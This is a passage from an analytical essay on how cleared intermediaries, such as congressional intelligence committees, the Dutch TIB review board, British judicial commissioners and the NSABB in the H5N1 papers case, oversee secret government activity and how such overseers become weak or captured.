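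The public learned the truth in June from Edward Snowden's leak. Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that he chose his answer deliberately.

In Clapper's defence, a truthful answer would have revealed a classified programme on live television. He could have offered to answer in private, although viewers might have guessed what that meant. Wyden's options were also poor. If he had contradicted Clapper, he would have revealed the secret. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but the Senate could have punished him, and he risked losing access to intelligence. A committee vote to publish would almost certainly have failed, because most members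 supported the programme.

The false answer misled the public more than the committee, whose members could learn about the programme in private. Someone watching the hearing could reasonably have assumed that a senator would object if an official said something untrue. Wyden was free to ask his question in public, but he could not tell his constituents that the answer was wrong.

### The report on CIA interrogation

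The Senate intelligence committee's investigation of CIA interrogation shows what legislators can do with enough time and access, though they had little access at first. In August 2002 the CIA began using harsh methods, including waterboarding, on Abu Zubaydah. It first briefed the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees a month later. Graham, who then chaired the Senate committee, repeatedly asked for more information. CIA staff discussed by email how to get "off the hook on the cheap", and the agency did not answer before he left the committee. Most members received no briefing until September 2006, on the day Bush revealed the programme to the public.

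Adler and colleagues write that the CIA's early briefings left out important facts and included false claims about how well the interrogation methods worked. Rockefeller took seven pages of notes at a briefing in March 2005 and asked whether the CIA had videotaped any interrogations. It had, but the official who briefed him did not say so. Rockefeller pushed for an investigation that year, but the committee's Republican majority refused. On 8 November the Senate also voted down a proposal for an independent commission, 55 to 43, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day.

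The Democrats then won the Senate in 2006, which made Rockefeller chairman, and in December 2007 the New York Times reported the destruction of the tapes. Hayden, who now ran the CIA, said that written cables recorded the same interrogations and offered to let the committee read them. Rockefeller sent two staff members, who worked through thousands of cables on nights and weekends. They found that the CIA had treated prisoners far more harshly than it had told the committee.

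In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. Republican members withdrew their support that September because they thought a new Justice Department investigation of the same events would interfere with it. The staff continued without them. According to Adler and colleagues, the staff reviewed 6.2 million documents and wrote 6,600 pages with 35,000 footnotes. The committee adopted the study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6.

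The investigators could compare what officials had told Congress with what CIA officers had written to each other at the time, which no briefing would have allowed. But they did not interview the officers. Republican members and the CIA criticised the study for this and disputed many of its conclusions, including its finding that the harsh methods had not produced valuable intelligence.

Publication took two more years. The committee voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to seek release, and then had to argue with the CIA over what to black out. The CIA's first version removed much information that officials had already made public. The committee and the CIA had also been in dispute over the agency's search of computers set aside for the investigators. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, less than a tenth of the study. The rest was still classified in October 2021,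 when the Senate voted to defend the committee against a lawsuit seeking its release, according to the Congressional Record (2021).

The committee never used its own power to publish the report. Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) criticised Senator Dianne Feinstein, by then the committee's chair, for not asking for the necessary vote. The committee instead asked the executive to declassify the summary, which gave the agency under investigation a large say in what the public could read.

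The investigation was also too late to affect most of the people it described. By the end of 2004 the CIA had finished interrogating most of the 39 prisoners on whom it used the harsh methods. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009, before the full study began. Seven years passed between the first reading of the cables and publication.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee had less access when it investigated British involvement in the mistreatment of detainees. Its members come from both Houses of Parliament, but the Prime Minister nominates them, and the committee has been in dispute with the government over who controls its staff. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and it generally cannot examine ongoing operations. The Prime Minister can also remove passages from its reports before publication. The committee read about 40,000 documents for its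 detainee inquiry, but the government would not let it question most of the intelligence officers involved. It stopped work and published what it had in 2018, saying it could not produce a credible full account on those terms.

### Why oversight is usually weaker

Few secret programmes get this much attention from Congress. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart puts much of the blame on Congress itself. She interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and compared the intelligence committees with other committees. Her figures end in 2010.

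She argues that members gain few votes from this work. Farmers cluster in particular states and reward senators who understand farm policy, but no state has a comparable group of voters who care about intelligence. Members also cannot tell their constituents what they have achieved. Hayden called the work "an act of patriotism", because it never wins a member a new bridge or road.

Expertise is scarce for related reasons. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Members of most committees can stay for decades, but the House limited service on its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. Graham said that learning the basics took up half of a senator's eight years on the committee. Zegart thinks the limits are better explained by members' wish to move on to committees that win more votes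 than by the common view that they stop members from growing too close to the agencies.

Congress's power over money is also weaker than it looks. The intelligence committees authorise spending, but separate appropriations committees provide the money, and agencies can go to them when the intelligence committees object. Rockefeller complained publicly in 2004 that the appropriators had kept a secret programme going after his committee had twice voted to cancel it. The New York Times identified the programme as a spy satellite whose cost had nearly doubled to $9.5 billion. According to Senator Kit Bond, the Senate's defence appropriators had so much else to fund that they usually spent about 20 minutes on the whole intelligence bill.

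Deeks adds that some members would rather not know about controversial programmes, because knowing could make them share the blame if something goes wrong and leave them less free to criticise. She also puts more weight than Zegart does on the executive's control of information. For example, Congress needed almost a year to obtain the rules governing the military's offensive cyber operations.

Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive told Congress everything immediately, because briefings are only as useful as the questions members ask. The interrogation case partly supports her, since the committee learned far more once it assigned staff to read the records. But members had asked good questions for years, including Rockefeller's about the tapes, and officials had ignored them or given misleading answers.

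She also expected oversight to stay weak whichever party was in power, because every member faces the same incentives. Yet the review of the cables began only after another party took control of the Senate. Party rivalry can evidently motivate oversight where voters' interest in intelligence does not, at least when a scandal is already in the news.

### What elections add

Weak oversight may also have benefits that outsiders cannot see, such as deterring officials from pursuing bad ideas. Intelligence officials told Zegart about "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the prospect of having to explain themselves at a future hearing.

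The main argument for legislators, though, is that they have the right to decide. An amicus has to guess how much privacy the public would give up for security, while a member of Congress can campaign on the question and lose an election over it. For this reason, Deeks considers members the best possible surrogates, despite the faults she lists. Their lack of expertise is easier to fix than an expert's lack of a mandate, since Congress could hire more specialists and insist that those specialists attend restricted briefings.

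Elections work less well as a check on how members handle secrets. Voters in West Virginia could judge Rockefeller on roads, mines and his public votes, but not on his response to the surveillance programme, because for more than two years the best evidence of it was a letter in a sealed envelope.

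## Cleared bodies that can refuse permission

Some cleared proxies have to agree before an activity can start. Senator Rockefeller, by contrast, could object to the NSA's surveillance, but it continued without his agreement.

Suppose the Dutch intelligence service wants to break into a hotel chain's booking system because a suspected spy often stays at its hotels. A proxy that argues, such as a special advocate or an amicus, can tell a court why the plan is unlawful, but the court may disagree. A proxy that reports, such as a congressional committee, can question officials and tell others what it learned, often after the break-in. A proxy that decides can prevent the break-in, because the service needs its permission first.

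A decider who is unconvinced or needs more time can hold up the operation, whereas an advocate who runs out of time makes a weaker argument and the case goes ahead. This gives the secret-holder a good reason to explain itself to a decider. But the decider is mostly under pressure to approve, because people may blame it for an attack that the hotel's records could have helped to prevent, and they will probably never hear about an intrusion it should have stopped.

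### How the Dutch board works

In the Netherlands, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) has reviewed and decided on the intelligence services' requests since May 2018. Two of its three members come from the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. At the end of 2025 it had 17 staff, including legal and technical advisers.

The TIB's annual report for 2025 describes the procedure. The civilian service (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD) first asks its minister for permission to use an intrusive power, such as hacking or phone tapping. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB, which checks whether the power is necessary, the harm is proportionate to the purpose, a less intrusive method would work, the operation is as targeted as possible, and the request meets the law's formal requirements. If the TIB finds the minister's permission unlawful, the service may not use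 the power.

The hotel plan might well pass the test of necessity but fail some of the others, because most of the guests are not under suspicion and the service may have an easier way to learn about one man's bookings. The board reported that in 2025 the services often wanted to use their powers on people or companies they did not consider a threat to reach someone they did consider one. The board accepts this in some circumstances but requires a stronger justification.

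The board can question the service or ask for a presentation before it rules. Permission usually lasts three months, and then the service has to apply again, so the board can ask what a long operation has produced. It has doubts about the interception of internet cables, for example, because the services were collecting more and more data but had obtained little relevant intelligence from it. The board takes this into account when the services ask to continue.

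In an emergency, the minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. The board reviews the case afterwards, and if it finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy what it collected. The services used the emergency procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. In four cases the board ruled that the services should not have used it, but imposed no consequences.

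The board sometimes publishes enough about a refusal to show what the service had planned. DutchNews (2019) reported that the board had blocked a plan to hack a company and download information about millions of its clients. The service had not justified the plan, and the board considered its scale disproportionate. The board did not name the company or the service.

Another refusal shows why a technical member is useful. In 2025 the MIVD asked for permission to hack a target but did not describe the technical risks. The board already knew such risks existed and ruled that neither it nor the minister could judge proportionality without a description of them. Judges without technical help could easily have missed the omission.

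### Refusal rates in three countries

Britain gives a similar power to judicial commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges. For the most intrusive measures, such as intercepting someone's calls, a minister or senior police officer approves a warrant and a commissioner must then agree. A panel of technology experts advises the commissioners but does not vote.

The TIB's figures for the last three years come from its annual reports, including TIB (2024) and TIB (2025). The British figures come from the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) by IPCO, the office that supports the commissioners. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two sets of 2025 figures for the FISC, the US surveillance court.

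| Body | Year | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TIB** | 2023 | 3,383 | about 150 | 4.4% |
| **TIB** | 2024 | 4,445 | about 160 | 3.6% |
| **TIB** | 2025 | 4,615 | 206 | 4.5% |
| **British judicial commissioners** | 2024 | about 7,200 | 13 | 0.2% |
| **FISC, final applications for electronic surveillance** | 2025 | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| **FISC, proposed applications for surveillance or searches** | 2025 | 257 | 3 in full, 15 in part | 1.2% in full, 5.8% in part |

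IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* takes the low British refusal rate as a sign that authorities prepare applications carefully and that commissioners are rigorous. Authorities may prepare applications carefully, but the rate would also be low if commissioners were deferential.

A low refusal rate can also mean the argument took place before the formal decision. The FISC's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider it. If the court raises concerns, the government can change the application or withdraw it. In 2025, the court granted 157 of the 257 proposals as submitted, modified the orders in 82 and denied the other 18 in full or in part. It therefore modified or denied about 39% of the proposals, even though it approved every final application for electronic surveillance.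 The figures do not show how many of the changes were important.

Older comparisons can mislead for the same reason. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the FISC had denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in the roughly 40 years before President Trump took office. Law & Crime reported that the court had modified another 391. Some of the increase probably comes from counting refusals that earlier figures left out, because the figures that include proposed applications only go back to 2015, when Congress required the courts to publish them. The court may also have become stricter.

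The Dutch and British rates also need adjusting before anyone compares them. British commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases in 2024 and approved most of them after the applicant explained or revised the request. The Dutch board can also ask questions, but it refuses flawed requests too and lets the services try again. It later approved almost 70% of the requests it had refused in 2025, for example after a service narrowed the operation, which left 60 refusals standing, or 1.3% of all requests.

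The adjusted Dutch rate is still about seven times the British one. The board may be stricter, but the British figures also cover police requests, and Dutch applications may be worse. The board described more than a quarter of its refusals of AIVD applications in 2025, and about 15% of its refusals of MIVD applications, as avoidable. These refusals involved mistakes such as missing information, which the board attributed partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

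The refusal rate can therefore rise because applicants become careless, or fall because they learn what the board will accept, without any change in the board's standards. According to Leiden University's *Constant Hijzen in the Volkskrant about the Dutch Review Committee* (2019), the TIB refused fewer requests towards the end of its first year, and the AIVD in particular had improved. The reasons for refusals, and what the services did next, are better evidence about a decider than the rate is.

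None of these figures show when the decider approved something because the secret-holder had left out or misstated a fact. In 2023 the British Foreign Secretary refused to show certain documents to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. No public authority had refused him before. He challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. In July 2026 his office, IPCO, published *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, about a case in which MI5 had given false evidence to that court and to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Those were court proceedings, not warrant applications, but a commissioner deciding on a warrant also depends heavily on what the agency chooses to disclose.

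### What changed in the Netherlands in 2024

A temporary Act that took effect on 1 July 2024 weakened the Dutch board's control over some operations, mainly in investigations into countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands. For several powers, the services no longer need the board's advance approval. In some of these cases a separate watchdog, the CTIVD, can instead intervene with binding effect during or after the operation.

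The Act quickly affected cable interception. Before the services collect intelligence from a cable, they sample its traffic to find out whether it is likely to be useful. The ordinary law required them to justify sampling each customer channel on the cable. The Act removed that requirement for the operations it covers, and in 2025 the services sampled more data streams, and more kinds of them, than before.

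The Act took powers away from the board but also gave it a new one. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the services must now get the board's approval before they collect data in real time about whom people contact and where they are. The change followed rulings by the European Union's highest court.

The CTIVD describes a general trend from binding approval in advance towards binding supervision during an operation. There is a reasonable case for this, because a reviewer beforehand has only the service's prediction of what it will find, while a supervisor can check what it actually collected. But if a supervisor objected to the hotel operation in its second week, the service would already have copied the records, and the supervisor could only order it to stop and delete them.

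The services applied the Act in only 70 of the requests they sent to the board in 2025, or 1.5%. That share is a poor measure of the Act's importance, because it excludes steps that no longer need the board's approval.

The Act also lets ministers appeal against the board's rulings to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The Defence Minister won the first appeal in May 2025. During the case it emerged that the board had misunderstood how much the minister had permitted and how the service would reduce the data it collected. The court annulled the refusal and told the board to rule again.

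The board now writes much longer rulings because it has to cover every legal point in case a minister appeals. This takes a lot of its small staff's time and has delayed some decisions.

One episode shows how reluctant a body can be to use its veto. A service asked the board to renew an operation that had run for years, this time under the temporary Act, and the board realised that it would have to refuse. It worried that the operation would stop during an appeal and that this would harm national security, so it suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law. It then refused the first request and approved the second, and the operation continued. This may have been sensible, since the operation evidently met the ordinary legal tests. But the board was helping an applicant avoid the effect of the board's own refusal, and the public knows about it only because the board chose to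 disclose it.

The government now plans a permanent law and intends to merge the two watchdogs. Both support a single body if it has binding powers. But in October 2026, the CTIVD and the TIB jointly called the government's bill unbalanced and warned of an "erosion of safeguards".

### The bird flu papers

The Dutch board protects people from unjustified surveillance. In 2011 an American board had to decide whether scientists should publish research that might help someone start a pandemic.

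The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that could be misused. That autumn it reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is often deadly to people but does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had submitted one to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, the other to Nature. Both papers described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among humans.

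The board had no veto. It sent its recommendations to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary, and the health department would then consult the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012). In practice the board's advice was very influential, because the journals and the government were waiting for it.

In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let someone copy the work. Readers would learn that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which health officials needed to know, but not which mutations were responsible. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard but wanted to contain the data hazard. The plan also included a secure way to give the full details to people who legitimately needed them.

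At a World Health Organization meeting about the research in February 2012, participants discussed unpublished data. Both authors then revised their papers. The US government reconvened the board in a closed session on 29 and 30 March, where members read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

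The majority gave several reasons for the change. The revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The members also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

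The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper read the same version as the others but disagreed about the danger. They thought his modified viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as lethal as the original strain, so the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted the benefits of publishing, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect such a virus before it spread.

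By March the compromise from December was also no longer practical. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that participants in discussions after the first recommendation had concluded that nobody could set up a secure way to share the details quickly, if at all. Without one, withholding the details from attackers would have meant withholding them from many health officials too.

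### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and one of the six, wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, to complain about the March meeting. The letter leaked in April. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he believed that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". (Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News, though it also reported the reply in detail.)

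He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. The board had not heard from people who tracked H5N1 in the field and could have said whether knowing the mutations would help their work. He called the classified briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard, partly because it did not consider irresponsible scientists copying the work in unsafe laboratories. He also reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about another mutation, not described in the paper, that gave the virus the same ability more directly, so the board would soon face the same question again.

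Osterholm thought officials had looked for a way out of an awkward situation instead of weighing the risks and benefits carefully, but he said he was not alleging a sinister motive. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, said Osterholm's letter raised "very valid points".

Patterson rejected the charge. She replied that officials had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had found no comments from him, and that he had not suggested any other experts. A US agriculture official and a senior World Health Organization official had attended to cover surveillance. Many members had told her they found the security briefing "thorough and helpful".

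Her answer about conflicts of interest is less convincing. She said that the board's own members were impartial experts and had discussed at length whether the papers would help an attacker. That does not explain why the outside advice on this question came from people with a stake in the answer. The NIH also had a stake, since it had funded the research and its officials had organised the meeting. The briefing remains classified, so outsiders cannot judge the dispute about it.

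### What a veto needs

The written tests used by the NSABB and the TIB put the burden of proof on different sides. The NSABB favoured publication unless the information could be directly misused to cause significant harm in the near term, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. In the Netherlands, the service has to show that an intrusion is justified, so the TIB refuses permission if the service leaves out something important. A body that reviews hazardous information needs to know which side to favour when the evidence is unclear. But a test cannot settle disputed facts, and the NSABB's members split largely over whether Fouchier's viruses were still lethal.

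Technical experts help with disputed facts only if they are independent. The people who know best how easily someone could copy an experiment often do similar experiments themselves. The Dutch board partly avoids this problem by having its own technical member and advisers, so it does not need to rely on experts chosen by the applicant.

It is harder to ensure that reviewers have enough time. The TIB received almost 100 requests a week in 2025 and dealt with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's approval. British commissioners face growing demand, but the Home Secretary cut their office's budget by about 4% for 2025–26, and Leveson warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or shallower inspections. A veto also works better early in a project. The NSABB said that scientists and officials should identify dangerous research near the start, not when a paper is ready to publish.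 By March 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made the viruses, and many people knew their methods.

When a body publishes its reasons, outsiders can check at least part of its work. The NSABB set out both sides' arguments without listing the mutations, so readers could see that the disagreement was mainly about how dangerous one paper was. The TIB publishes its most common grounds for refusal and sends a secret annex to a parliamentary committee.

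Appeals can correct a reviewing body's mistakes, as one did in the Dutch court in 2025, but so far they mostly help the secret-holder. Dutch ministers can appeal when the board refuses a request. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an official whose warrant a judicial commissioner rejects can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider it. The Dutch board approved more than 4,400 requests in 2025, and the people affected seldom know enough to object. If only refusals can be appealed, courts can correct a board only when it is too strict. One remedy would be to let the CTIVD, which sees how operations turn out, appeal approvals.

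## How proxies are captured

A proxy is captured when it serves the secret-holder it is supposed to check. It could look harder, object or report a problem, but it has stopped trying, or somebody chose it because it would not try. When the Dutch board saw that it would have to refuse a long-running operation, it suggested that the service also apply under a different law. The suggestion may have been sensible, or the board may have grown too close to the services it reviews.

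A weak proxy wants to check the secret-holder but cannot. From outside, it can look just like a captured proxy, since both let bad decisions through. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the proxy would do with more help. A captured proxy would use it to write the same approvals faster, while a weak one would use it to challenge the secret-holder. With help from a lawyer and an engineer, Senator Rockefeller would probably have pressed his objections to the NSA's surveillance much harder. British special advocates, who complained about poor support, would have used better support against the government.

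A proxy can be captured without being bribed, and often without acting in bad faith. Capture can also be partial, as when a committee questions an agency fiercely about its budget but hardly at all about its informers. Weak proxies can become captured too, since they may stop arguing after losing every argument.

### Choosing the checker

The simplest way to get a friendly proxy is to appoint one. In written testimony to the Senate in January 2026, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center objected that Congress had come close to doing this in the 2024 surveillance law, by weighting the choice of amici towards former government personnel (Goitein, 2026).

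That preference has an innocent explanation, since people who have worked with surveillance systems understand them. Former officials also have a better record than the criticism suggests. Amy Jeffress and David Kris both pressed for stricter rules than the FBI wanted. The greater risk may be the questions that former officials don't think to ask. Jeffress asked for written reasons, while civil liberties groups wanted warrants. She may have been realistic about what the court would accept, or her career may have made the smaller change seem sufficient.

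In Britain, an excluded party can ask for a particular special advocate, but the lawyer must first pass a "taint check", which establishes whether they have already seen closed material, usually in another case, that bears on the new one. The check is sound on security grounds because an advocate can talk freely with the excluded party before seeing the closed material in the new case, and one who already knows part of the secret could give it away by asking a question or staying silent.

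The check can also rule out the lawyers who know most. Rachel Toney's success in al-Libi's case, for example, depended on files from an earlier case. Since the government holds both sets of files, an excluded party cannot tell whether an advocate is tainted or has just been troublesome in the past. Where a case has two advocates, a less drastic solution would be for the untainted one to hold the early meetings with the excluded party while the tainted one stays away.

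Selection can extend to what an honest proxy hears, which was Osterholm's complaint about the speakers at the H5N1 meeting.

### Access as a favour

Deeks writes that some members of Congress avoid challenging the executive because they fear losing intelligence that it is not required to share. This fear is hard to document because a member who decides not to object leaves no record of the decision.

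A proxy could get into the habit of holding back objections to keep her access. Suppose a committee chair receives a monthly briefing on a surveillance programme by custom, not by right. She has doubts, but if she objects publicly, the briefings may stop and nobody in Congress will be watching the programme. She decides to save her objection for something worse. The same reasoning will apply next month, so she may never object.

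Access can also shrink without anyone refusing a request. An agreement with the Prime Minister lists the organisations that Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, and in 2013 it named seven. From 2018 the government moved some security work to teams in other departments, including those for education and for business and trade, but did not add those teams to the list. The committee therefore needs the Prime Minister's permission to extend its oversight. So far this has weakened the committee, but it also lets ministers grant or withhold wider access as a favour.

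### Who pays the staff

A more basic problem is that the same committee's staff are civil servants employed by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. This mattered less when the committee oversaw only MI5, SIS and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2013 Parliament added two units inside the Cabinet Office to the committee's remit, so the staff then worked for a department they were investigating.

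The government and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament agreed that the committee's staff should leave the Cabinet Office, but they could not be moved to Parliament. The government promised safeguards in the meantime. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), those promises "have been completely ignored in recent years" and the staff came under "exceptional pressure". The committee also shrank while the Cabinet Office units it oversaw more than doubled in size.

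| | 2013 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee's staff posts** | 15.1 | 9 |
| **Committee's annual budget** | £1.84 million | £1.425 million |
| **Joint Intelligence Organisation staff** | just over 50 | 116 |
| **National Security Secretariat staff** | just over 100 | more than 233 |

The committee said these problems and its outdated remit had at times left it unable to do its legal duty. In March 2024 it voted unanimously to set up an independent office. The Deputy Prime Minister agreed to 15 extra temporary posts shortly before that year's general election, but officials did not act before Parliament dissolved.

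The committee made the dispute public on 1 May 2025 in a notice that described an "oversight crisis" (Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, 2025). The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference* reported that the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards. Twelve days after the notice, officials confirmed the extra posts in writing. The timing suggests that the publicity helped, though it may not have been the only cause, since the committee had been asking again since January.

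The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament on 20 April 2026 that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget and staffing the committee wanted, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). But the government had not given up control. Officials were still discussing the "best operating model" with the committee and reviewing the agreement that sets its remit. Any new agreement needs the Prime Minister's consent, and Britain has since changed Prime Minister, as SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* reported.

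Most of this account comes from the committee, which wanted more money. But the government's decision to pay suggests the complaint about resources had merit. The committee does not appear to be captured, since it publicly attacked the department that employs its staff. The staff are at greater risk of capture. A civil servant who hopes for another government job has a reason to go easy on the people who may offer it. Reviewers who depend on fees from AI labs could face a similar temptation.

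### Dismissal and intimidation

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of September 2001 to examine whether counterterrorism programmes protect Americans' rights. Its members can read classified files and serve six-year terms. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that they did not resign and received notices of termination. The President also dismissed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the other two in suing over the firings, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The dismissals left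 the board with one member, too few for a quorum.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal and ordered the board to take the two men back. He wrote that if the President could remove members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling. The appeal raised the question of whether Congress had placed any limit on the President's power to remove members.

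The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026 the justices held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. LeBlanc and Felten's case was still undecided on 13 November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel of that court was considering removals from two small boards.

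Losing its quorum weakens a board but does not mean it has been captured. Capture could follow when new members arrive, because the President chooses them and they know what happened to their predecessors. The public has already lost a source of information. When Goitein told the Senate in 2026 how many internet communications the NSA copied from cables, she used a figure of about 85.3 million a year, from the board's 2023 report.

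The CIA could frighten the Senate staff who investigated its interrogation programme, even though it could not dismiss them. The staff read the agency's records on computers it supplied, in a building it had leased, and the CIA had agreed to stay out of their part of the network. In March 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that the agency had searched it anyway. The CIA wanted to know how the staff had obtained drafts of an internal review, which she said supported many of the committee's findings. The CIA's acting general counsel, who had earlier been a lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation programme, had also referred the matter to the Justice Department as a possible crime by the staff.

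The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. That July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and that the criminal referral was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, and a review panel appointed by Brennan recommended against disciplining the five, partly because it found the rules for the shared network unclear.

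The pressure did not stop the investigation, and weeks after Feinstein's speech the committee voted to seek publication. But its staff had learned that thorough work could lead to a criminal referral, which may make future investigators more cautious.

### Thinking like an insider

Some proxies come to share the secret-holder's outlook without any threat or reward. Deeks writes that some members of Congress over-identify with the intelligence agencies, and that others defer to them because they think officials have deeper experience. She cites a 2017 press report that the intelligence committees relied on former spies as staff. That is understandable, because former spies know where to look and the House committee has about two dozen staff to oversee an intelligence workforce of 107,000. But some practices that would shock an outsider may seem normal to them.

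Secret work probably strengthens the effect. A reviewer may read threat reports every week and meet conscientious officials, but never meet anyone those officials wrongly suspected. Friends and critics who might challenge the reviewer's views cannot see the evidence. This cause of capture is plausible but the least well documented, because someone whose outlook has gradually shifted would sincerely deny it, and nobody outside can compare the reviewer's judgment with the files.

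### Capture or informed agreement

A proxy who usually agrees with the secret-holder may be right. Someone who has read the intelligence may know that the threat is worse than outsiders think, and so approve a programme that alarms them. Treating every agreement as a sign of capture would also make proxies useless, since nobody would believe them when they said a secret decision was sound.

Most members of the Senate intelligence committee supported the bulk collection of phone records, and classified successes might have persuaded them. Unusually, this could be tested, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also studied the classified record and published its findings in January 2014. The board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.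 That makes it less likely that hidden successes explained the senators' support. It does not prove that the agencies had captured the senators, who may have valued the programme as insurance. Two of the board's five members also disagreed with the majority's view that the programme was illegal.

A second cleared reader with no ties to the secret-holder is one of the best sources of evidence about whether a reviewer has been captured. Suppose a government gives 40 old surveillance requests to its regular reviewers and to a panel of newly cleared outsiders, and ten of the requests contain serious errors that a careful reader could find. If both groups find about eight of the errors, the reviewers' usual approvals probably reflect the evidence. If the outsiders find eight and the reviewers find three, the reviewers may be captured, or they may just be overworked. Giving them more time would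 help to show which, since extra time should help overworked reviewers but not captured ones.

How a proxy reacts to bad news also helps show whether it has been captured. The US surveillance court, for example, turned against the FBI's search rules once it learned how many improper searches there had been. A captured court would have been more likely to excuse them. Other signs of capture are that reviewers object less the longer they serve and become more critical after they leave.

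These tests still depend on the secret-holder's records. Goitein notes that court opinions and an inspector general's report suggested the FBI had broken the rules less often since 2024. But the FBI had neither tracked nor audited searches its staff ran by one method. A judge who relaxed because of the official figures would have been misinformed, and therefore a weaker check on the FBI.

### Proxies that the secret-holder needs

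Deeks thinks technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies can sometimes check the American executive better than Congress or the courts, because the executive needs their cooperation. Companies run the systems that foreign hackers attack, states and cities run elections, and allies have intelligence and territory. All three can question an official's claims with less fear that the official will stop talking to them.

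Some of her examples involve real pressure. Britain made some intelligence sharing conditional on assurances that American forces in Iraq would treat detainees humanely. Germany refused to supply intelligence that would let the United States use lethal force against German citizens. Technology companies went to court for the right to publish how many surveillance orders they received, and won some disclosure. Companies can also know things that official overseers do not. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said he first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference.

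But Deeks concedes that these outsiders face some of the same pressures as legislators. A company may keep quiet to protect a government contract or to keep receiving early warnings about threats, and some of its security staff may be former intelligence officers who trust their old colleagues. Allies also worry about losing access to American intelligence.

These outsiders' interests can also differ from the public's. A company might dispute an accurate finding that a foreign state was behind an attack because that state is a customer. An ally might stay silent about a mistake in American intelligence because it will lead the United States to detain someone the ally dislikes. For these reasons, Deeks wants such outsiders to supplement Congress and the courts, not replace them.

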